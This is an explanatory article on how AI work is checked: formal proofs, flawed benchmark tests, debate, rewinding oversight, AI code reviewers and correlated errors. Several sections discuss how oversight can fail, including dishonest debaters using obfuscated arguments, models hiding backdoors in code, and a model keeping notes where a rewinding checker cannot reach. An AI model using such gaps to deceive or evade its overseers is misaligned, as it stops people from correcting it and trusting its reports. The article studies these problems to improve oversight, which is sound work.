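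In this kind of network, each unit either passes its number on or outputs zero. With 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive units, and within any one combination the network is a weighted sum. The tool tries to rule out large groups of combinations at once to avoid checking each one. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. In practice, the work can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

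Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove more modest claims, such as that changing each number in a particular photograph by up to 0.01 will not alter its label. Such a proof rules out the attack on the dog classifier described earlier, but only for that photograph. No similar proof exists for the overall behaviour of a large language model, partly because of the model's size and partly because nobody knows how to write "gives sound medical advice" as a formula, so there is no statement to prove.

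### Tests have errors too

Most software gets tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the test's author expected, so it also works without AI judgement. But people, and increasingly models, write the tests, and both make mistakes.

SWE-bench Verified is a well-known benchmark for programming models. It contains 500 real problems from open-source projects and uses tests to decide whether a model's fix is correct. It is called "Verified" because software developers screened the problems for OpenAI in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had repeatedly failed to solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. Some tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and others checked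 for features missing from the problem description.

That amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all 500 correctly might have scored as low as 84%. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that one and found faults in it too.

Answer keys can be wrong too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. In June 2026 it published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, even though professional mathematicians had written them.

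In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, the model's repeated failures showed the engineers where to look, but the engineers decided whether the model or the test was at fault. Strong models can help in this way with any benchmark. If several of them independently reach the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key is worth rechecking. Models are less likely to draw attention to a test that is too lenient, because a pass gives people no reason to investigate.

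Models can also write the checks. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) gave a model another model's answers, each labelled right or wrong, and had it write short Python functions to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The software ran the functions on the labelled answers, showed the model some of their mistakes, and prompted it to revise them. After 20 rounds, the software kept the best set of one to six functions. A person can read these functions, and their results do not depend on how confident an answer sounds.

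They scored the sets by F1, a number between 0 and 100 that is high only when the functions pick out correct answers with both high precision and a high catch rate. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.4's first attempt scored 38.8 and its final set scored 80.1. On tasks that required a series of software calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 55.6 to 96.4. Claude Haiku 4.5's functions for checking code did not improve.

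These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the scores seem to come from the same labelled answers that guided the search. A harder test applied the finished functions to answers from a different model. GPT-5.4's mathematics checks held up fairly well, falling from 80.1 to 74.8, but its checks for software calls fell from 85.1 to 49.7, no better than its first attempt. The method also needs labelled answers to start from, so somebody must already have a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

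### What an imperfect check is worth

A checker that makes mistakes can still raise the share of accepted work that is right. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 70% of them right. A checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 665 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so about 92% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, 180 wrong answers get through, and the share drops to about 79%.

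| Answers right before the check | Wrong answers the checker accepts | Accepted answers, right and wrong | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 665 and 60 | 92% |
| 70% | 60% | 665 and 180 | 79% |
| 30% | 20% | 285 and 140 | 67% |

The last row uses the better checker on harder questions, where the system gets only 30% right. The checker is no worse than before, but a third of the answers it accepts are now wrong. A company that measured its checker on easy questions would be too confident about hard ones.

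Retrying also makes it more likely that a wrong answer will be accepted. Suppose a system cannot answer a question correctly. If it submits ten different wrong answers and the checker has an independent 20% chance of accepting each, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This is one reason a formal kernel is valuable. Its chance of accepting an invalid proof is so close to zero that even a million attempts are unlikely to get one accepted. The rate at which AI reviewers accept wrong work has to be measured, and the measured rates are well above zero.

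### Debate

Many important questions have no formal statement, no tests and no answer key. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for such questions in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models give different answers to a question, then take turns making short statements to support their own answer and expose faults in the other's. A weaker judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so that honest debaters usually win.

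A dispute over a long sum shows why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose two models disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge doesn't have time to add them up.

1. The first model states its total, and the second says that it is wrong.
2. The first model gives subtotals for the top and bottom halves. The judge checks that they add up to the total.
3. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong as well. The second model says which.
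4. The first model splits that half in two, and the process repeats.
5. After ten splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge looks at it.

The judge did ten small additions and read one of the 1,024 numbers. A million numbers would take 20 splits. The judge never had to know where the error was, because the second model had a strong incentive to find it.

Irving and his co-authors proved a general version of this, assuming that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never misjudges a small step. Without a debate, a judge who can only check evidence quickly is limited to problems in NP. With a debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. PSPACE includes questions such as whether the first player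 can force a win in certain board games, where a winning strategy has to work against every possible reply.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. It identified 88.9% when two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. This shows that a weak judge can do better when opposing debaters choose the evidence. However, these debaters could only reveal real pixels as evidence, while debaters who argue in words can also make false statements.

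### Errors that nobody can locate

Debate is harder than the column of figures suggests, because in that example the second model could always find the wrong half by adding it up. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano, who had been studying debates between people, described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when the error can't be found so easily. A dishonest debater may present a long, flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but does not know which step to attack.

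Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,024 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. A fast test tells the honest debater that the number is not prime, so one of the 1,024 claims must be false. But no known method would find the factor in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, and a guess would be right about once in 1,024 attempts. (In this particular case the honest debater could show the judge the fast test. Other questions may offer no such way out.)

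The judge then sees a tidy argument from one debater and the other debater's insistence that it contains a mistake somewhere. Accepting the argument rewards obfuscation, but rejecting it lets anyone defeat a long, correct argument by claiming that it must have a flaw.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to name the false one. The prover can challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate then moves to that smaller claim. In the example of the large number, the estimator can say that each range has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of containing no factor. The prover does not know where the factor is either, so it cannot show that any estimate is wrong. But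 together the estimates imply that, on average, one range contains a factor, so they do not support the claim that none does.

The reply works only if the honest prover's argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not overturn the conclusion. A chain of 1,024 steps that must all hold is not stable, because slight doubts about each step add up, as small failure rates do over an agent's many steps. An honest prover would need several independent lines of support for its conclusion. Scientific and practical claims often have these, but a mathematical proof or a claim that a program is secure may not. The result is also a theorem about idealised players and does not show that training would produce such players.

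### Rewinding the model

A further objection is that debate relies on one of the two models being truthful. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, point out that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model deserves trust. Their method needs only one model. The checker saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different question, which would be impossible with a person. The model has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit its first.

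Suppose a model has reviewed a company's records and concluded that the company broke a particular law. The conclusion rests on thousands of small judgements, and a human expert could check any one of them but not all. The model first commits to a full set of these judgements, encoded so that a checker can test the whole set by reading only small parts of it. The checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the judgements. It then picks a few at random and questions the model about them, rewinding the model before each question so that its answers cannot depend on one another. Finally, it compares the model's answers with the expert's.

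Random checks would probably miss a single false judgement, so Guan and colleagues restrict the method to robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements is wrong. If that share is 5%, a false conclusion requires more than 5% of the judgements to be false, and a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them more than 95% of the time. The sample size depends on the share, not on the number of judgements. In an experiment that used a digit classifier in place of the human expert, the checker consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, while doing the largest computation directly would have taken about 67 million consultations. Checking saved much less running time. It was faster only for computations with more than about seven million consultations, and it took an eighth as long on the largest.

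The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the checker does not rewind, as an agent with access to files or the internet might. The robustness requirement also excludes some of the hardest cases. A program with one security hole is insecure however good the rest is, so checking a sample of its parts would offer little protection.

### When the system outgrows its overseer

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the system being overseen becomes stronger than its overseer. They had models of different abilities play four games against one another, with one side as the overseer. The overseer had to judge a debate in one game and find a backdoor that its opponent had hidden in code in another. The other two were a war game and a version of Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify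 a hidden traitor.

The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games out of 11. They then used the results to estimate how likely oversight would be to succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability. They assumed people could close the gap in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee one stronger still. Even with the best number of stages, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden backdoor and 9.4% for the war game. All four estimates were lower for larger gaps.

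These percentages come from simple games and fitted curves, so they are not forecasts for any real system. The differences between the games are probably more reliable than the exact numbers. When an overseer judges a debate, the stronger model's opponent points out its errors, but an overseer looking for a backdoor has to search the code alone for a single flaw that its author wanted to hide.

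## How well do AI reviewers find errors in work written by AI?

An AI reviewer is a model that reads a piece of work and reports errors in it. Researchers have tested AI reviewers mostly on code, because people can often confirm a bug by running the program. The best AI reviewers find errors that people overlook, but in independent tests they have missed more than half of the errors they were supposed to find.

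### The first AI critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) collected human-written criticisms of summaries and trained a model to imitate them. The same model also wrote summaries, so it could criticise its own work. A typical task was to summarise the setting of a story, and a useful criticism might be that the summary didn't mention that the story took place in a video game.

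The researchers then asked people to find as many faults as they could in a summary. Those who saw eight of the model's criticisms found about 50% more faults than those who worked alone. People might have accepted bad criticisms too easily, so the researchers also had writers produce misleading summaries and record the subtle flaw in each. Readers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms to be valid, close to the 73% for unassisted readers.

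In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people missed more than half of the flaws planted in summaries, even with help from AI-written critiques. The task was also fairly easy, since a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better summaries, with faults that were harder to find, but improved faster at criticising than at writing. However, a model could sometimes tell that a summary was flawed but not point out the flaw, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models. A criticism that a person can check is much more useful than a warning that something is wrong somewhere.

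### Learning from planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to review code written by ChatGPT. They used reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of its critiques. But a rater who does not know where the bugs are may not notice when a critique misses one or makes one up. The researchers therefore planted bugs:

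1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written and added a subtle bug.
2. She described the bug as if she had just found it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, she was also supposed to check that an existing AI reviewer missed it in at least one of three attempts.
3. She compared several critiques of the altered code. She scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it had found her bug, whether it included trivial complaints or imaginary problems, and how good it was overall.
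4. The researchers trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict the overall scores.
5. They trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse than critics whose training included code with planted bugs, probably because raters disagreed more about which critiques were good when they had no known bug to look for.

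A critique that makes more claims is more likely to catch a given bug, but it is more likely to include invented bugs too. The researchers controlled this balance with a search. They repeatedly forced CriticGPT to pick out another passage of the code and comment on it, keeping the most promising versions and producing 28 candidate critiques. They added a bonus to each candidate's reward-model score for every passage it commented on, and chose the one with the highest total.

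Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and a critique with five comments scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter one ranks higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. Raising the bonus therefore catches more bugs but also produces more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining CriticGPT, but they did not know which balance would be best for the people who rate ChatGPT's answers.

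### What CriticGPT caught

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors whom OpenAI paid to help train ChatGPT. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the test, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time.

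On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's in 63% of comparisons. Their preference also reflects how clear and concise the critiques were, so this figure is not a catch rate. A contractor had already noticed these bugs in ChatGPT's work, so the comparison could not show how well CriticGPT finds natural bugs that people overlook. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the specialised software involved. The researchers believe that some people could certainly outperform the models.

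Another test in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) examined whether CriticGPT could find overlooked errors. It reviewed answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors looked again with its critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When other contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they rated only 6% as similarly poor. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. A few contractors may also have believed a false criticism, since the paper reports that invented bugs sometimes misled them. Still, CriticGPT seems to have found real errors that the first contractor had missed, though many more of its warnings did not hold up.

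The researchers also formed teams in which a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time, which was no better than CriticGPT's own result. The teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, although still more than unaided contractors' critiques did. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they helped more with false alarms than with missed bugs.

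In training, CriticGPT learned to ignore many kinds of error that contractors had seldom planted. It also worked only on short pieces of code, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines.

An early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors with harder code. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, without running either. The researchers had needed many attempts by ChatGPT to get correct solutions to these problems, but the critic had only one attempt at each review. Even if checking work is easier than doing it, a checker may fail when the author has had far more attempts.

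### A reviewer in daily use

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had moved from experiments to a reviewer that programmers used every day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reviewer works. The reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's programming product, and checks every pull request inside the company. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

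Most earlier AI reviewers were given only the changed lines of a program, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. But a change can look correct and still break a distant part of the program that relied on the old behaviour. OpenAI's reviewer can read all of a project's files and run code. For example, it can check whether a function fails on an empty list by running the function on one. In OpenAI's tests, this access helped GPT-5 catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved it further.

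Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for higher precision, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to report a suspected bug only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

(chance the comment is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a suspected bug has a 60% chance of being real and fixing it now would save two hours. Checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. On average, the comment saves 0.6 × 120 − 15 − 0.4 × 10 = 53 minutes, so the reviewer should make it. The reviewer should leave out a comment about a spelling mistake if it saves one minute and takes two to deal with, even if it is certain to be right. Each project can adjust this balance by asking for only the most serious problems or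 for everything the reviewer can find.

When OpenAI trains models to write code, it sets the automated checks that grade their work to catch as many mistakes as possible, because no programmer has to read the false alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, and that more than 80% of users' reactions to comments are positive. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors act on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

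These are the developer's own figures, and none of them measures the share of bugs the reviewer catches. If a reviewer reported one bug in 20 and authors fixed every bug it reported, they would act on 100% of its comments, but 95% of the bugs would get through. Authors can also ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. She had sometimes dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's work that it was right.

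OpenAI came closer to measuring a catch rate by testing the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious ones using a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But an earlier AI reviewer had first found those bugs, so the test could not count bugs that both reviewers miss. The catch rate was also consistently lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and it fell faster on Codex's code when the reviewer had less computation. One possible explanation is that the reviewer and the author are the same underlying model.

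Trębacz and colleagues warn that over-reliance is a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee that code is safe. In her talk, Trębacz said OpenAI was already starting to see this. OpenAI had also seen fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, though it gave no figure, which suggests the reviewer helps somewhat. A clean review is weaker evidence than it may appear, because OpenAI designed the reviewer to leave out its less certain findings.

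### Independent tests

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much AI reviewers miss. Researchers at Nutanix, a software company, built *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) from bugs that users of open-source Python projects had reported and programmers had later fixed. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that had introduced it, then asked AI reviewers to review the resulting 174 pull requests, each with one known bug.

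The best reviewers, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known bugs. They found 46% and 49% of the most severe ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, even though 78.0% of its comments were useful.

A reviewer can do well on usefulness and badly on catch rate because usefulness is a share of its comments, while catch rate is a share of the known bugs. Suppose a reviewer makes 50 comments on 100 pull requests that each contain one known bug. If 39 of the comments are useful and 8 of those each identify a different known bug, 78% of its comments are useful but it has missed 92 of the 100 bugs. A programmer who reads only the comments would have a good impression of this reviewer. OpenAI's figures have the same limitation.

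A catch rate of one third looks better given that every bug had already got past whatever checks the project used at the time. An AI reviewer that finds a third of them adds something to those checks, but it would be a poor replacement for them. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide which changes to accept.

The true figure could be higher, because the researchers did not test the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. It could also be lower, because they made the test easier by using a model to remove bugs that it judged impossible to detect from the code. The bugs and their fixes have also been public for years, so the reviewers may have seen some of them in training. Models also decided whether each comment matched the known bug. On a sample of 60 comments, one of these models agreed with the majority of three expert developers 72% of the time,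 and the developers often disagreed with one another.

A reviewer can also criticise and revise its own review before submitting it. *CR-Bench* (March 2026), the first version of the benchmark, found that this raised the catch rate but added a lot of noise, especially with small models. In the November version, self-revision improved both the catch rate and the usefulness of the comments for all four models tested. The two versions used different models and measures, so it is unclear whether the noise is still a problem.

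The other benchmark starts from problems that human reviewers did notice. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turns people's review comments into automatic tests. An AI reviewer reviews the same pull request, a separate AI agent revises the code to follow the reviewer's comments, and the test checks whether the revision dealt with the problem the person had raised. Taken together, the AI reviewers, which included Codex and Claude Code, solved only about 40% of the tasks.

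This measure is strict because the AI reviewer must both find the problem and suggest a suitable remedy. In one case, a programmer had limited some text to 200 characters. The human reviewer recommended a type of field with no such limit, because users might need more space. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested raising the limit to 400, so its review failed the test. The AI reviewers also often raised concerns that the human reviewers had not, and they received no credit for these even when the concerns were valid.

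The two benchmarks suggest that AI reviewers find some bugs that people miss but overlook many problems that people notice, which is a good reason to use both human and AI reviewers. But the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* date from before AI wrote much open-source code, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how well AI reviewers check code written by AI. OpenAI's comparison suggests that such code may be harder for them to check.

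### Rejecting more or judging better

Asking an AI reviewer to look harder, in the hope of catching more errors, can make it reject more correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models with three ways of asking whether code met its requirements, and the models often rejected code that did. More detailed instructions, such as asking a model to explain its decision and propose a fix, could increase these wrong rejections, because the model reported faults that did not exist and gave persuasive reasons for them.

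Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) found a similar problem in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*. When models checked longer series of planned actions at once, they rejected more of the faulty plans but also more of the correct ones, so they became no better at telling the two apart.

Suppose a checker reviews 100 programs, of which 20 are faulty. It rejects 12 of the faulty programs and 16 of the correct ones. To raise the catch rate, its owner tosses a coin for each program the checker passed and rejects it if the coin lands heads. On average, this rejects 4 more faulty programs and 32 more correct ones. The catch rate rises from 60% to 80%, even though the coin tosses are unrelated to whether a program is faulty.

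| | Faulty programs rejected (of 20) | Correct programs rejected (of 80) | Catch rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original checker | 12 (60%) | 16 (20%) | 40 points |
| Original checker plus coin | 16 (80%) | 48 (60%) | 20 points |
| Better checker | 16 (80%) | 8 (10%) | 70 points |

The checker with the coin and the better checker have the same catch rate, but only the better checker has improved at telling faulty programs from correct ones. The last column is a simple measure of this ability. It is zero for a checker that rejects everything, passes everything, or decides entirely by tossing a coin.

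An organisation that tests a reviewer only on planted bugs could mistake a more suspicious reviewer for a better one. The test also needs to include correct work and count how often the reviewer rejects it. Every pull request in *CR-Bench-v2* contains a known bug, so although its usefulness score penalises bad comments, it does not show how often a reviewer would object to a correct pull request.

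Even the better checker in the table would raise mostly false alarms if errors were rare. If only 2 in 100 programs were faulty, about six in seven of the programs it rejected would be correct.

### Confirming a flaw by running the program

A reviewer can catch more errors without raising more false alarms if it has a reliable way to test its suspicions. The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that this can work well for security flaws in ordinary software. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, explained that the scoring rewarded teams for proving that a flaw existed as well as for finding and repairing it.

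The organisers planted 70 flaws for the 2025 final round. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the finalists together found 54 (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), in an average of 45 minutes per repair. Each successful task, such as a proof or a repair, cost about $152. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams combined language models with established methods that analyse a program's code or run it on many inputs.

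The 77% is the combined result of seven teams, and a single system found fewer. NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* reports that the runner-up's system found 28 flaws and repaired 19. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, so the systems can find natural errors. Their catch rate for such errors is unknown because nobody knows how many the 54 million lines of code contained.

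A system proves a flaw by producing an input that triggers it. For example, if a model reports that a program may not handle very long file names, the system creates a file with such a name, opens it in the program and records the crash. Nobody then has to rely on the model's judgement or on how convincing its explanation sounds.

This lets a machine discard most of the false alarms before a person sees them. Suppose a model flags 1,000 possible flaws, of which 20 are real. A person who had to investigate them all would waste 98% of her time. If the system can trigger 15 of the real flaws and none of the imaginary ones, she has 15 reports to read, all of them real. The model can then flag possible flaws much more freely, since a wrong guess uses a little computation and no human attention. OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, has to hold back uncertain findings because people will read them.

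But the other five real flaws disappear along with the false alarms, because a reviewer can fail to trigger a flaw that exists. Confirmation also requires a sign of failure that a machine can recognise. A crash is easy to recognise, but a payroll program that deducts too much tax can run without crashing. To confirm that error, the reviewer needs a specification or a test that gives the right answer, and tests can be faulty too. Repairs are harder to confirm than flaws, because a change that stops the crash may break something else.

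### Beyond code

Most work cannot be confirmed by running it, so researchers have also tried to get better judgements from the reviewing model itself. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method that compares several attempts at a task and picks the one most likely to be right. The paper tests the method on programming, robotics and medical records.

A model that grades work usually gives a single score, such as 5 out of 5, which doesn't show how confident it was. Before writing the score, the model assigns a probability to each possible score. If it gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, their average scores are 4.6 and 4.9. Both attempts would ordinarily get a 5, but the averages show which one the model rated higher.

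Kwok and colleagues combined this with a 20-point scale, repeated grading, and separate grades for whether the attempt met the requirements, produced the right output and ran without signs of error. On pairs of programming attempts, one right and one wrong, each of these changes raised the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly from between 73% and 76% to about 78%. Random guessing would get 50%. Each additional repetition of the grading helped less, because repetition averages out random mistakes but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

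In one example, two attempts at speeding up a database query looked equally good, but only one had properly checked that the new query gave the same results. Over 100 gradings on the ordinary five-point scale, the model preferred the right attempt 12 times and called it a tie 88 times. With the averages and a 20-point scale, it preferred the right attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Forcing a choice this way worked better than settling the 88 ties by coin toss, which would have brought the right attempt's total to about 56. But the model never preferred the wrong attempt on the ordinary scale, and a person could have taken a tie as a sign that the case needed a closer look.

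The method also worked on tasks without code. The model was shown pairs of videos of robots following the same instruction, and it picked the robot that had made more progress 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% when it gave ordinary grades. On a set of tasks using simulated medical records, picking the best of five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

On a benchmark of long programming tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 83.1% of the time with a single attempt. When it made five attempts and a method using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reviewer picked one, the success rate was 86.5%. A perfect checker would have reached 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash is much weaker than GPT-5.5, so this is some evidence that a weaker model can usefully check a stronger one.

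Kwok and colleagues also suggest using the scores to follow an agent's progress during a task. The scores rose steadily in successful runs (a correlation of 0.85 between score and time), but they also tended to rise in failed runs (0.77). A rising score is therefore only weak evidence that the agent will succeed.

Choosing the best attempt also differs from checking whether an attempt is correct. In 7.9% of the programming tasks, all five of GPT-5.5's attempts were wrong, but the method still chose one. It always chooses one, because it only ranks attempts against one another and cannot reject them all. In another 5.6% of the tasks, it chose a wrong attempt when a correct one was available.

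## Do AI checkers make the same mistakes as the systems they check?

Suppose an AI system gets 5% of its cases wrong, and a checker also fails on 5% of cases. If their failures are unrelated, the checker misses 5% of the system's errors, leaving 0.25% of cases wrong (0.05 × 0.05). In a million cases, that reduces 50,000 errors to 2,500. But if the checker tends to fail on the same cases as the system, it will miss far more than 5% of the errors. In the worst case, it fails on exactly those cases and misses all 50,000.

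Experiments show that AI models, even those from rival companies, make errors on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Checking one model with another is usually still useful despite these correlated errors. A checker's published failure rate does not reveal them, because it measures how the checker did on a test set, not how well it catches the errors of a particular system.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

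Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several people independently write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result, so a mistake in one version should do no harm. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says interest was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Now that language models write code cheaply, people are experimenting with many versions again.

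The method depends on programs failing independently. If two programs do, and each fails once in 1,000 runs, they fail together once in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the results with those from a program they had already tested thoroughly.

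Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed together.

All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then appeared in programs from both universities, so they didn't come only from bad habits that students had picked up at one university. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming also made several mistakes that others made.

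One of the shared faults was a geometry mistake. The programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they could do by checking whether the angle the points formed was 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. If the failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed together even once.

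The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, notably Algirdas Avižienis, who argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a group led by NASA, which included one of the critics, had since done the same analysis on 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion.

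Voting still helped. The average program in the original experiment failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1.5.

### Why independent work fails together

The students' programs did not fail independently, even though the students wrote them independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that this can happen because some inputs are harder than others and cause trouble for everybody.

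Define the difficulty of an input as the share of all programmers whose programs would fail on it. (Eckhardt and Lee call this the "intensity" of coincident errors.) If an input has difficulty *d*, two programs chosen at random both fail on it with probability *d*². Averaging this over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be the square of the mean. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Joint failures are therefore more common in any realistic task than they would be if failures were independent.

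Suppose 90% of the cases are easy, with a 1% chance of failure, and 10% are hard, with a 50% chance:

| | Share of cases | Chance that one program fails | Chance that two both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard cases | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All cases | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

Joint failures are about seven times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently (0.059², or about 0.35%). If one program checked the other, it would miss about 43% of the other's errors (2.5 divided by 5.9), far more than its overall failure rate of 5.9%, because most of the errors are on the hard cases.

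A third program adds little in this example. A majority vote of three fails on 5.0% of cases, compared with 5.9% for a single program, because on the hard cases a majority is as likely to be wrong as right. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail on only 1.0%.

Language models find the same problems hard too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared two small models from different companies, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, on 128 mathematics problems. Their success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, and each model solved 38 of the problems less than 5% of the time. Treating their failures as independent suggested that using both models would solve about 5 percentage points more problems than using the same number of attempts by one. The actual gain was 1.6 points. In a set of 500 software problems, 26 defeated all 175 of the agent systems that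 people had entered. (The set is SWE-bench Verified, so its faulty tests may account for some of these.)

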